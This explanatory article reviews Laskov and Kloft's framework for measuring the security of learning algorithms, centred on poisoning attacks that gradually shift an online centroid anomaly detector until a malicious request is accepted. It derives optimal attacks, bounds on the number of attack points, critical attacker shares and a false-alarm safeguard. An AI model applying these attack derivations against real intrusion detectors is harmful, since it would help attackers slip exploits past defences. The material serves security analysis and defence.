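# Laskov and Kloft's 2009 framework for measuring the security of machine learning

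## Poisoning attacks on anomaly detectors before 2009

In *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, Pavel Laskov and Marius Kloft proposed a way to measure the security of a learning algorithm. Their method is to model the learner and the attacker formally, work out the best attack, and bound what that attack can achieve. They published the four-page paper in November 2009 at AISec, an ACM workshop on security and artificial intelligence. Their example was a program that looks for unusual data and keeps learning from incoming data, including data an attacker sends.

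Most learning theory assumes that a program's training data and the data it later processes come from the same fixed probability distribution. This assumption allows for noise but not for an attacker who chooses data to make the program fail, as often happens in computer security.

### The centroid detector

Traditional intrusion detection relied on rules that experts wrote for known attacks, and such rules often miss new ones. An anomaly detector instead learns what normal data look like and flags whatever differs too much, so it can flag attacks that nobody has seen before. For example, PAYL, which Wang and Stolfo described in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2004), learns how often each byte value occurs in the normal traffic to one port of one machine. It then flags new traffic whose distance from that profile exceeds a threshold.

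Anomaly detectors raise false alarms because unusual activity is not always malicious. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports tests of an email virus detector that he and colleagues at Berkeley had built by 2005. Its anomaly detector alone wrongly flagged 16.5 to 18.5 percent of normal emails. The figure fell to 1 percent or less only after a second program, trained on known viruses as well, rechecked the flagged messages.

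A centroid detector is about the simplest anomaly detector there is. It represents each piece of data (a web request, say) as a point $x$ in a space with one dimension per measured feature. From $n$ training points it computes the mean, $c$, and it flags any new point farther than a fixed radius $r$ from that mean:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j, \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } \lVert x - c \rVert > r.$$

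With two features, the normal data can be plotted as dots on a plane. The detector computes their average position and raises an alarm for any new dot outside a circle centered there. With more features, the circle becomes a sphere.

This simple method has some advantages. It avoids estimating the full probability distribution of normal data, which takes a great deal of data when there are many features and isn't needed to detect whether a point lies in a sparsely populated region. The method also works with kernel functions, a standard way to measure distances in a transformed space, so a sphere there can correspond to a complicated region in the original data. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, cite applications ranging from intrusion detection to the analysis of jet engine vibration data.

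### How an outsider moves the centre

Normal traffic differs between day and night and changes when a company installs new software. A detector trained only once would slowly go out of date, so operators retrain it. In the extreme case, called online learning, they retrain it after every new data point. This takes very little computation for the centroid detector. If the current mean $c$ summarises $m$ points, a new point $x$ moves it to $c + (x - c)/(m+1)$, so the operator doesn't need to store the old points.

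Nobody checks the incoming data by hand, so to guard against bad data, the detector usually learns only from points it accepts as normal and discards the rest. The radius stays fixed. Operators tend to set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and Kloft and Laskov point out that attackers could also tamper with a radius learned from the data.

The rule about accepted points stops an attacker from sending data far out in the direction of the exploit they want to get through, but they can still move the sphere gradually. Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point $A$, which currently lies outside the sphere. The attacker sends a harmless point just inside the edge of the sphere, on the side facing $A$. The detector accepts it, and the mean shifts slightly towards $A$. The sphere shifts with the mean, so the next harmless point can lie a little farther out. After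 enough repetitions, $A$ is inside the sphere. This is a poisoning attack, in which an attacker adds crafted points to the training data so that the detector later accepts a malicious point.

The attacker never needs to break into the machine that holds the training data. Kloft and Laskov compare the situation to having "append" permission without "write" permission: the attacker can add to the data but can't alter what is already there. Anyone who can send requests to a public web server is in that position. They also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current position of the centre. That is pessimistic but not absurd, because someone who can eavesdrop on the traffic to a server sees roughly the data that the detector learns from. (It also follows a habit of cryptographers, who don't count on the secrecy of a method for its security.)

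To measure the progress of such an attack, let $c_0$ be the centre at the start, $c_i$ the centre after $i$ attack points, and $a$ the vector of length one that points from $c_0$ towards $A$. The relative displacement is

$$D_i = \frac{(c_i - c_0)\cdot a}{r},$$

that is, how far the centre has moved towards the target, measured in radii. Sideways movement doesn't count. If $A$ starts out three radii from the centre, the attacker has to reach $D = 2$, at which point $A$ lies exactly on the edge of the sphere.

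### Where poisoning fits among attacks on learning

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley supplied the vocabulary that later authors use for such attacks. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) distinguishes causative attacks, which influence training through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which only look for weaknesses that the learner already has. Either kind can be an integrity attack, which gets something malicious accepted as normal, or an availability attack, which causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable and its operators may switch it off. Attacks also range from targeted, aimed at one particular point, to indiscriminate.

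Poisoning a centroid detector is a targeted causative integrity attack, because the attacker has a specific $A$ in mind. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) give an equivalent from spam filtering in *The security of machine learning*. A spammer first sends innocent messages that use the same words as a planned advertisement in a different order, so that a filter that looks only at individual words learns to let the advertisement through. Disguising an exploit as ordinary traffic, without affecting the training, would be an exploratory integrity attack.

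Causative attacks on availability can require very little malicious training data. Nelson describes experiments on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, in which the attacker's emails contained many ordinary words. After learning from these emails as spam, the filter began to reject legitimate mail. With 10,000 messages in the original training set, 101 attack messages were enough to make the filter unusable. It was therefore not obvious that the centroid detector would resist poisoning any better.

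### The infinite-window bound

In one idealised case it does. Blaine Nelson showed this in a 2005 master's thesis, prompted by the realisation that the team behind the email virus detector had never considered malicious training data. He and Anthony Joseph published the result at a workshop in 2006, and it also appears in the paper by Barreno and colleagues.

The analysis concerns a detector with an infinite window. The window is the set of training points that count towards the mean, and an infinite window never drops any. Suppose the detector starts with $n$ normal points and the attacker sends every point after that. The $k$-th attack point becomes one of $n + k$ points, so it moves the mean by $1/(n+k)$ of its distance from the current centre. That distance can't exceed $r$, or the detector would discard the point. The $k$-th attack point therefore moves the centre by at most $r/(n+k)$,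 and it does so when it lies on the edge of the sphere in the direction of $A$.

Dividing by $r$ and adding up the steps gives

$$D_i \le \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

The second inequality holds because each term $1/(n+k)$ is smaller than the area under the curve $1/x$ between $n+k-1$ and $n+k$, and these areas add up to the logarithm. The cap on step $k$ doesn't depend on where the earlier points went, so no strategy can beat taking the largest possible step each time.

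Solving for $i$ gives the number of points that an attacker needs in order to reach a displacement $D$:

$$i \ge n\,(e^{D} - 1).$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ initial points, $D = 2$ takes about 6,400 attack points and $D = 5$ takes about 147,000. Each additional radius nearly triples the number of attack points needed, because every accepted attack point is included in the mean and reduces how far later points can move it.

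These numbers are for a detector that updates after every point. If it retrains only $T$ times during the attack, the attacker has to send points in batches, and every point in a batch is tested against the same sphere. Nelson treated this as a version of the block-stacking puzzle, in which the blocks must lean as far as possible over an edge. With $D$ measured in radii, his bound becomes $n\,[(1 - D/T)^{-T} - 1]$ for $T$ larger than $D$. An attack that spans fewer retrainings therefore needs more points. With ten retrainings, reaching $D = 5$ from 1,000 initial points would take about a million attack points instead of 147,000.

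The radius also strongly affects how many points the attacker needs, as Barreno and colleagues noted, because displacement is measured relative to it. Reaching a target three radii away takes about 6,400 points. If the defender halves the radius, the same target is six radii away, so the attacker needs $D = 5$ and 147,000 points. However, the smaller sphere causes more false alarms because it leaves more normal data outside.

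The exponential bound offers little protection when the target is close to the sphere. If each web request is one data point, a single machine sending ten requests a second can send 6,400 in eleven minutes and 147,000 in about four hours. The protection becomes substantial when the target is far away and the detector starts with a lot of data. With a million initial points, $D = 5$ would take the same machine more than five months.

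The assumption that the attacker supplies all new data makes the bound conservative. In practice normal traffic keeps arriving and on average pulls the centre back, so a real attacker should need more points than the formula gives. (Kloft and Laskov later worked out what happens when the attacker controls only a fraction of the data.)

The assumption that the detector never drops a point is much harder to defend. As points accumulate, each new one moves the mean less, which slows both the attacker and the detector's adaptation to legitimate changes. A detector with 147,000 points in its mean gives the next one a weight of about 1 in 147,000, whoever sent it. Eventually the detector hardly adapts to anything, although adapting was the reason for using online learning. Nelson concedes that the model "lacked a realistic policy for retraining". A detector with a finite window can keep adapting,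 but it loses the exponential protection.

### The older theory of malicious errors

Theorists had studied corrupted training data well before anyone applied the idea to intrusion detection. The best-known result is from Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). In their setting a learner receives labelled examples of some unknown category, positive and negative, and has to find a rule whose error rate is below $\varepsilon$. With probability $\beta$, an adversary with unlimited computing power replaces an example with anything at all. Kearns and Li proved that, for essentially any interesting class of categories, no learner can succeed unless

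$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For 90 percent accuracy, the adversary has to control less than about 9 percent of the examples.

The proof uses two candidate categories that differ on two points: $u$ belongs only to the first and $w$ only to the second. Suppose the first category is the true one and $u$ makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its honest positive examples. Then $u$ appears with probability $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$, and the adversary inserts $w$ with probability $\beta$. If the second category is the true one, the adversary swaps the roles of $u$ and $w$. When $\beta = (1-\beta)\varepsilon$, that is, $\beta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, the positive examples have the same distribution in both cases, and the same method works for the negative examples. The learner can only guess which category is true, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of at least $\varepsilon$.

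This result holds however much data or computing time the learner has, but it doesn't transfer to anomaly detectors. They get no labels, only data they presume to be normal. Kearns and Li also studied learning from positive examples alone, where the tolerable error rate can be far lower still, but they kept the fixed category and judged the learner on negative examples as well. Network traffic has no such fixed category, because what counts as normal changes over time.

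Kearns and Li also address a different question, whether any algorithm can keep its overall error rate low under the worst possible distribution of data. Someone who runs a centroid detector wants to know how much work it takes to get a particular exploit past that one algorithm. In the example with $D = 2$, the target falls inside the sphere only once the attacker's points make up 86 percent of the training data, nearly ten times the share at which Kearns and Li's theorem rules out 90 percent accuracy. Kloft and Laskov judged that the earlier theory had no connection to the learning algorithms in current use, including anomaly detectors.

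### What the 2006 paper left open

Nelson and Joseph's infinite-window bound seems to have been the only proved limit before 2009 on what poisoning can do to an anomaly detector. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, called Nelson and Joseph's analysis the only previous work on the security of anomaly detection, which is slightly overstated if demonstrated attacks count. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008) describes poisoning a detector that learns the main directions in which a network's traffic varies. The attacker adds highly variable junk traffic along one route for a week, so that the detector misses a denial-of-service attack on the same route the week after.

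Barreno and colleagues acknowledged that much was missing from their work. They suggested extending their model by adding normal data at every round of training, to cover attackers who control only part of the stream. They also listed quantitative measurement of the effects of attacks among the most important directions for research, because it would let people compare the security of different algorithms. They thought testing each algorithm against a known attack would not be enough, since adversaries would respond by inventing attacks that the test had left out. Their list also included security proofs, by which they meant only bounds on how much information a learner leaks to someone who probes it, not limits on the damage an attack can do.

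## The four steps of the 2009 paper

Laskov and Kloft addressed the problem of measurement in a short position paper. The workshop's proceedings, ACM's *AISec '09* (2009), list it first among the 10 papers accepted from 24 submissions. In the abstract, they report that experiments on the centroid detector confirmed that their bounds were tight, meaning that attacks came close to the theoretical maximum.

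They had worked on this example since at least 2007, when they presented *A poisoning attack against online anomaly detection* at a workshop of the machine learning conference NIPS. According to NeurIPS's *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, the organisers wanted to know whether different security applications had common problems, and whether theory could guide research on them. Of the 12 works that Laskov and Kloft cite in 2009, several describe single attacks, such as fooling spam filters with innocent words or feeding noise to programs that generate worm signatures. Others prove limits, such as Nelson and Joseph's infinite-window bound, in particular settings. The framework is a method for deriving such a limit from an attack.

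### From a formal model to a bound

Kloft and Laskov divide the framework into four steps in their 2012 article, where they credit it to the 2009 paper:

1. Formalise the learner and the attacker. The analyst writes down where the data come from, what each side wants to maximise or minimise, what the attacker knows (the algorithm, its parameters, its current state) and which data the attacker can influence.
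2. Specify the attacker's constraints. The attacker may control only part of the traffic, have a limited number of points to send, or be able to change each item only slightly. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed must also keep the false alarm rate low.
3. Find the optimal attack. The analyst can prove that some attack is the best or search for it numerically. It may be the best for a single update of the detector, or the best over a whole sequence of updates.
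4. Bound what the optimal attack achieves. The result could be a probability of success, a number of attack points or, for the centroid detector, how far the centre can move.

The bound applies to every attacker who fits the model only if the analyst has proved that no attack does more damage than the one found. Without that proof, the result shows only that an attacker can do at least that much damage.

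### What the attacker knows

In the 2010 and 2012 papers, the attacker can add data but not alter existing data, and knows the training data, the algorithm and the current centre. The detector starts with only normal data.

Laskov and Kloft justify giving the attacker the algorithm by appealing to Kerckhoffs's principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a 19th-century cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A centroid detector has no key, and the closest equivalent is its training data, which Laskov and Kloft also give the attacker. This assumption goes further than Kerckhoffs did, and it depends on the attacker being able to eavesdrop on the traffic.

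Lowd and Meek had objected to this kind of assumption in *Adversarial Learning*, calling it unrealistic to suppose that an attacker has perfect knowledge of a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail). They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to construct attacks, and gave efficient algorithms for doing so when the classifier is linear. Kloft and Laskov cite this work to support their own position, since an attacker who can reverse-engineer a classifier doesn't need anyone to reveal it.

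An upper bound on what a fully informed attacker can achieve also holds for attackers who know less, so a defender can rely on it. A finding that the detector is insecure is more open to the objection that real attackers may know less and target their attacks less well.

Kloft and Laskov compare their kind of result to the analysis of cryptographic algorithms. Cryptographers measure a cipher by the work needed to break it. A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, and each additional bit doubles the work of trying them all. The infinite-window bound has the same exponential form. But a cipher's designer can choose a longer key, while the displacement an attacker needs depends largely on where the exploit lies. The defender can influence that displacement only by changing the radius or the features the detector measures.

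### The steps applied to a detector that forgets

The simplest example in the 2010 and 2012 papers is a detector with a finite window of $n$ points and an attacker who supplies all new data. Discarding old data is useful because a detector's environment can legitimately change. dblp's index of the workshop where Laskov and Kloft presented their framework, *2nd AISec@CCS 2009*, also lists a paper by Angelos Stavrou and colleagues on the need to update anomaly detectors when this happens.

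Each time a new point enters a full window, something has to leave. Under the average-out rule, the detector removes an imaginary point that lies exactly at the current mean. Its update is therefore

$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \frac{1}{n}(x - c_i),$$

and it needs to store only the mean, not the $n$ points. This completes the description of the learner. The attacker's objective is the relative displacement $D$. There is no limit on how many points the attacker may send or on their share of the data. The only restriction is that the detector learns only from points it accepts.

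To find the optimal attack, write the attack point as $x = c_i + b$, where $b$ is its offset from the centre. The detector accepts it only if $\lVert b \rVert \le r$. With $a$ again the vector of length one pointing towards $A$,

$$D_{i+1} = D_i + \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{b\cdot a}{r} \le D_i + \frac{1}{n}.$$

The two sides are equal when $b = ra$, so the best point again lies on the edge of the sphere in the direction of $A$. This is the greedy-optimal attack, the one that moves the centre as far as possible at each single step. As with the infinite window, it is also the best over the whole sequence. Adding up the steps gives

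$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad i = nD.$$

For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, the two kinds of window compare as follows:

| Displacement $D$ | Attack points, infinite window | Attack points, average-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 22 million | 10,000 |

At ten requests a second, reaching $D = 5$ now takes a little over eight minutes instead of four hours. Forgetting makes almost no difference for a target just outside the sphere, because even the infinite window gave little protection there.

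The exponential protection came from the original data. In both cases, the attacker reaches displacement $D$ when the weight of the original points in the mean has fallen to about $e^{-D}$, which is 0.7 percent for $D = 5$. With an infinite window, the attacker can reduce that weight only by outnumbering the original points, 147 to 1 in this example. With the average-out detector, every update multiplies the weight of all earlier data by $1 - 1/n$, so 5,000 updates are enough to reduce the weight of the original 1,000 points to about 0.7 percent.

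Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. With $n$ at one million, reaching $D = 5$ takes five million points, or nearly six days at ten requests a second. The detector also needs a thousand times as long to follow a real change in the traffic.

The attacker doesn't need precise knowledge for this attack. Suppose the attacker keeps every point 10 percent inside the edge of the sphere to be safe, and each point misses the right direction by 30 degrees, with the sideways errors cancelling out. The centre still moves at 78 percent of the maximum speed, so the attack takes about 28 percent more points. For this detector at least, the dispute about perfect knowledge makes little difference to the conclusion about its security.

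### Other ways of forgetting

Replacing average-out with random-out, which drops a randomly chosen point, doesn't restore any of the protection. The dropped point lies at the current mean on average, so the expected displacement is again $i/n$.

Under oldest-out, the detector drops the point that has been in the window longest. This is worse for the defender than average-out, although Kloft and Laskov treat the two as essentially equivalent. Average-out removes a point at the current mean, which has already moved towards $A$. Oldest-out first removes the original normal points, which lie farther back, so each replacement moves the centre by more than $r/n$. If the original points leave in an order unrelated to their position, the displacement after $i$ attack points is about $(1 + 1/n)^i - 1$ until they are all gone. It reaches 1.72 after $n$ points, compared with 1 under average-out. The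 centre then moves at about twice the average-out speed, and with a window of 1,000 the attacker reaches $D = 5$ after roughly 2,700 points.

Nearest-out looked more promising to Kloft and Laskov. The detector drops whichever stored point is closest to the new one, which tends to keep the window diverse. An attacker who sends many similar points would mostly replace their own earlier points. Here the analyst needs numerical optimisation to find the best attack. For each stored point $x_j$, the attacker looks for the location $x$ that solves

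$$\max_x \; (x - x_j)\cdot a \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_j\rVert \le \lVert x - x_k\rVert \text{ for all } k, \quad \lVert x - c\rVert \le r.$$

The attacker maximises the progress made by replacing $x_j$ with $x$. The first constraint ensures that $x_j$ is the stored point that the detector drops, and the second ensures that the detector accepts $x$. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. The attacker solves one problem for each of the $n$ stored points and sends the best solution.

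This finds the best single step, but not necessarily the best sequence. As the sphere moves, a stored point can end up so far behind that it is no longer the nearest stored point to any acceptable new point. The detector then never drops it, and it keeps holding the centre back. Kloft and Laskov's attacker watches for such cases and replaces a point before this happens, even if another replacement would bring more immediate progress. They found the full sequence too hard to analyse and studied its effect in simulations, so their attack on nearest-out is strong but not proven to be the strongest.

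### Earlier work on adversarial classification

Researchers had already analysed optimal adversaries for classifiers. The closest precedent in method is *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature of a message and compares the total with a threshold. It gains or loses utility depending on whether it classifies a message correctly, and may also lose utility for each feature it measures. The spammer loses utility for each change to a message and gains utility if the message gets through.

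If a spam message exceeds the threshold, the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that would bring it below. Dalvi and colleagues express this as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each change is either made or not. The spammer makes the changes only if they cost less than the gain from getting the message through. The filter then adopts its best response to this strategy. The analysis mostly stops after one move by each player, because there are generally too many possible strategies to compute a full equilibrium. Like Kloft and Laskov, Dalvi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything relevant about the classifier, but their attacker disguises messages after training instead of tampering with the training data.

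Kloft and Laskov's 2012 article finds two of their four steps, the formal model and the optimal attack, in the work of Dalvi and colleagues. Dalvi and colleagues tested some constraints on the attacker in experiments but did not treat them in theory. Kloft and Laskov also say that this work did not analyse the attacker's gain at all, which is a little harsh, because the integer program gives the minimum cost of disguising any particular message, a measure of the attacker's effort. However, Dalvi and colleagues have no general formula, like $i = nD$, that relates effort to effect, so a new problem must be solved for every message.

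In *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), Globerson and Roweis wanted classifiers that don't depend too heavily on any single feature, since a feature may change or disappear after training. Ofer Dekel and Ohad Shamir developed a related approach in 2008. Kloft and Laskov describe both methods as training a classifier against the worst possible corruption of its input, with a limit on how many features the adversary can corrupt. Constraints on the attacker are therefore central to both. Neither measures how much the attacker gains, although Dekel and Shamir relate a classifier's accuracy to its robustness.

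These authors mainly wanted to build better classifiers, whereas Laskov and Kloft wanted to measure the security of a given one. Laskov and Kloft's bound on the attacker's gain also had a precedent in Nelson and Joseph's result, which combined a formal model, an optimal attack and a limit on its effect. Kloft and Laskov prove that result again using their own steps and describe their 2010 analysis as an extension of it. The individual steps were thus mostly familiar by 2009. Laskov and Kloft's contribution was to combine them into a general procedure that explicitly includes the attacker's constraints.

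### Whether experiments could do the same job

Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments cannot establish security, because security concerns events that could happen, even if they never happen on average. This argument is sound, since a detector that withstands a hundred attacks may still fail against one that nobody tried. But a single successful attack is enough to show that a detector is insecure, so simulations can show this for nearest-out without a proof that the attack is optimal. If the simulated attack had failed, the defender would have learned very little.

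A proof, however, covers only attackers and detectors that fit the model. It cannot establish that the initial data were clean or that the attacker can construct the points the theory calls for. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that when the detector measures distances in a transformed space, the optimal attack point there may not correspond to any real input. The upper bound still holds, but an actual attacker may make slower progress than it allows.

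Vilhelm Verendel raised a broader doubt in *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), a survey of attempts from 1981 to 2008 to express security in numbers. He found the validity of most of this work unclear, largely because researchers had seldom compared their methods with empirical data. Laskov and Kloft's framework came too late for the survey. It is less exposed to the criticism than a method that produces a security score from loosely justified assumptions, because its assumptions are explicit and an experimenter can measure its quantities (points sent, distance moved). But Verendel doubted whether such numbers describe the security of systems in operation, and $D = i/n$ doesn't resolve that doubt. It measures the effort one attack takes, not the chance that someone will attempt it or find an easier way in.

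Kloft and Laskov accept much of this. They doubt that any analysis could be meaningful for every attack in every circumstance, and conclude that it has to address specific attacks on specific algorithms. But they became more confident about the framework. In the 2010 preprint they "believe" that it can be used for quantitative security analysis of learning algorithms, and in 2012 they state that it can be used for any such analysis. This is compatible with their doubts if the procedure is general and each bound is specific to an algorithm and attack. Every new algorithm or attack then requires a new proof, and the centroid detector is among the easiest cases.

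Even for that detector, a bound on poisoning doesn't rule out other attacks. Kloft and Laskov exclude mimicry, in which an attacker disguises an exploit as normal traffic. An attacker who can rewrite an exploit so that it falls inside the sphere doesn't need to move the centre. One who can only bring it closer to the sphere can combine mimicry with poisoning, and the relevant distance is then to the closest version of the exploit that still works.

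## Bounds on a limited attacker, 2010 to 2012

In the calculations so far, the attacker supplied every new point, and only the detector's acceptance test limited them. In their 2010 conference paper, Kloft and Laskov added the more realistic constraint that the attacker supplies only part of the incoming data. They left out a second constraint, on false alarms, for lack of space, but included it in their technical report of February 2010 and in its revised version, a 2012 journal article. These papers carry out all four steps of the framework for the centroid detector.

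### A ceiling on displacement

The attacker's share, $\nu$, is the fraction of incoming training points that come from the attacker. In Kloft and Laskov's model, each incoming point is independently an attack point with probability $\nu$, and otherwise a normal point drawn at random from a fixed distribution whose mean is the starting centre $c_0$. They study the average-out rule because it is the easiest to analyse, and at first they assume that the detector accepts every normal point, however far the sphere has moved.

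The best place for an attack point is still the edge of the sphere in the direction of $A$, where it moves the centre forward by $1/n$ of a radius. A normal point lies on average at $c_0$, which is now $D$ radii behind the centre, so on average it pulls the centre back by $D/n$. The expected displacement therefore follows

$$E(D_{i+1}) = E(D_i) + \frac{\nu}{n} - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\,E(D_i),$$

where $i$ now counts all arrivals, including normal ones. The attacker's push is constant, but the pull of the normal data grows with the displacement. The two cancel when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$. Starting from zero, the solution is

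$$E(D_i) = \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\,\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

The factor in square brackets approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the expected displacement stays below $\nu/(1-\nu)$ however long the attack lasts. To reach a displacement $D$, the attacker needs more than the critical share

$$\nu_{\text{crit}} = \frac{D}{1+D}.$$

The critical share is the fraction of the line from the centre to the exploit that lies outside the sphere. The exploit starts $1 + D$ radii from the centre, and $D$ of those radii lie outside, so the fraction is $D/(1 + D)$.

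An exploit that requires $D = 0.18$ fails if the attacker supplies 14 percent of the traffic, because the expected displacement levels off at 0.163. With 16 percent, the expected displacement passes 0.18 after about $3.45n$ arrivals and levels off at 0.190. For a window of 1,000, that is 3,450 arrivals, about 550 of them from the attacker. An attacker with full control of the traffic would need 180 arrivals.

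(The 2012 article prints the condition for failure the wrong way round, as a distance smaller than $\nu/(1-\nu)$. An attack fails when the displacement it requires is larger than that.)

The critical share has the same algebraic form as Kearns and Li's limit of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, with displacement in place of the error rate. Both come from a balance between malicious and honest data. But Kearns and Li's limit applies to every learner, whereas the critical share applies only to one kind of attack on one detector. That attack fails, on average, when the share of malicious data is below the critical share.

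Kloft and Laskov describe the ceiling as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound for the infinite window. That comparison is a little unfair, because the exponential bound assumes an attacker who sends all the traffic. Against an attacker with a limited share, an infinite window has the same ceiling, since the attacker's push and the normal traffic's pull balance at the same displacement. The ceiling therefore comes from the normal traffic, not from forgetting old data. An infinite window also slows the attacker down. With 16 percent of the traffic, reaching a displacement of 0.18 takes about $31n$ arrivals, compared with $3.45n$ for a finite window.

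### The false-alarm safeguard

The assumption that the detector accepts every normal point fails for large displacements. Kloft and Laskov take all normal points to lie within one radius of $c_0$. At $D = 2$, the displaced sphere touches the original one at a single point, so the detector would reject practically all normal data and nothing would pull the centre back. Rejections can begin at much smaller displacements, and each one helps the attacker by removing a point that would have pulled the centre back.

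Kloft and Laskov therefore propose monitoring the false alarm rate, the fraction of normal points that the detector wrongly rejects. If this rate exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, the detector stops updating and returns to a safe earlier state.

As long as the rate stays below the threshold, the attacker benefits from rejections in two ways. At most a fraction $\alpha$ of the normal points no longer pull the centre back. The rejected points also tend to lie on the side away from $A$, so the mean of the remaining normal points shifts towards $A$, which adds at most $\alpha$ radii per normal arrival to the push (before dividing by $n$). The total push is then at most $\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)$, and the coefficient of the pull is at least $(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)$. Setting them equal gives the new bound:

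$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the earlier ceiling. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the critical share for an exploit at $D = 0.179$ falls from 0.152 to about 0.148. The first figure was slightly too high because it ignored rejected normal points, so the drop doesn't mean that the safeguard helps the attacker.

The formula greatly understates the protection against distant exploits. At $D = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, it implies that an attacker controlling about two thirds of the traffic could succeed. But the centre can't move that far without the detector rejecting nearly all normal data. If the operator measures the false alarm rate accurately, the safeguard stops such an attack however much traffic the attacker controls.

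The false alarm rate is difficult to measure accurately. If the threshold is too low, updates will be switched off most of the time, and if it is too high, attacks will get through. To choose a threshold, Kloft and Laskov simulated poisoning with various shares of attack data and recorded the highest false alarm rate over 10,000 arrivals and ten runs. They concluded that 0.005 would not disrupt normal operation. But they estimated the rate on 500 held-out requests, so the threshold corresponds to only two or three rejected requests. For real use, they suggested caching new data, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough for a confident estimate before training on it. The operator also has to know which alarms were false to calculate the rate.

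Someone with a large enough share of the traffic could repeatedly trigger the safeguard to stop the detector from adapting. This would be an availability attack, which the analysis doesn't cover.

### Nearest-out in simulation

These theorems apply to average-out. For nearest-out, which drops the stored point closest to the new one, Kloft and Laskov simulated the greedy-optimal attack, again with the attacker in full control. They drew 100 initial points from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions and set the radius for a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. They sent 500 attack points in a random target direction and averaged the results over ten runs.

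The centre's displacement grew linearly with the number of attack points, so nearest-out doesn't restore the exponential protection. The speed depended heavily on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the displacement after 500 points was comparable to that under an infinite window, but in 100 dimensions the centre moved faster than under average-out.

Kloft and Laskov explain this with a rough geometric argument. Each stored point has a cell, which is the set of locations closer to it than to any other stored point. An attacker who replaces that point can gain roughly the radius of its cell. If $n$ equal balls fill a sphere of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions, each has a radius of about $r\,n^{-1/d}$. For $n = 100$, this is $0.1r$ in two dimensions, $0.56r$ in eight and $0.95r$ in 100. The argument matches the trend but not the exact speed, since it never gives faster progress than under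 average-out.

### Tests on web traffic

For a more realistic test, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute FIRST. They used a random sample of 2,950 of the 145,069 requests as normal data. The malicious data were 69 attack instances from 20 exploits in Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to probe systems for weaknesses. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, adjusted for length.

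There are almost 17 million possible three-byte sequences, but their occurrences in web requests are correlated. In samples of 1,000 requests, 250 dimensions were enough to capture 99 percent of the variation. That is still many dimensions for nearest-out, and the simulation suggested that an attacker would make fast progress.

In the first test, the attacker had full control of a nearest-out detector with a window of 250 requests. All 20 exploits got through after the attacker overwrote 2 to 35 percent of the window, or about 5 to 88 requests, which takes little effort. The centre moved at roughly half the average-out speed, which Kloft and Laskov attribute to the approximations they had to make with real requests.

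The exploits were too close to the sphere for this test to show much about the difference between finite and infinite windows. With 250 initial points, reaching $D = 0.18$ takes 45 attack points under average-out and 49 with an infinite window.

Kloft and Laskov then computed the critical share for each exploit, using 1,000 training requests and a radius that gave a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the sphere, and their critical shares ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 percent, which the text of the article rounds to "5 to 20 percent". Fifteen of the 20 exploits had critical shares above 13 percent. The table gives four examples, with the attack points and the last column calculated from the formulas above for an average-out window of 1,000.

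| Exploit | Required displacement | Attack points, full control | Critical share | Critical share, $\alpha = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 | 58 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 97 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| eDirectory Host | 0.153 | 153 | 13.2% | 12.8% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 179 | 15.2% | 14.8% |

How hard it is for an attacker to supply 15 percent of the traffic depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating so much traffic on a highly visible site would probably be prohibitively expensive. This is plausible for a site that receives thousands of requests a second. But the Fraunhofer server received only about ten a minute, so an attacker could reach a 16 percent share by sending two a minute. With a window of 1,000, even the most distant exploit would get through in about five hours. Kloft and Laskov say that limiting the attacker's share isn't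 sufficient protection, and they present the false-alarm safeguard as a more active defence.

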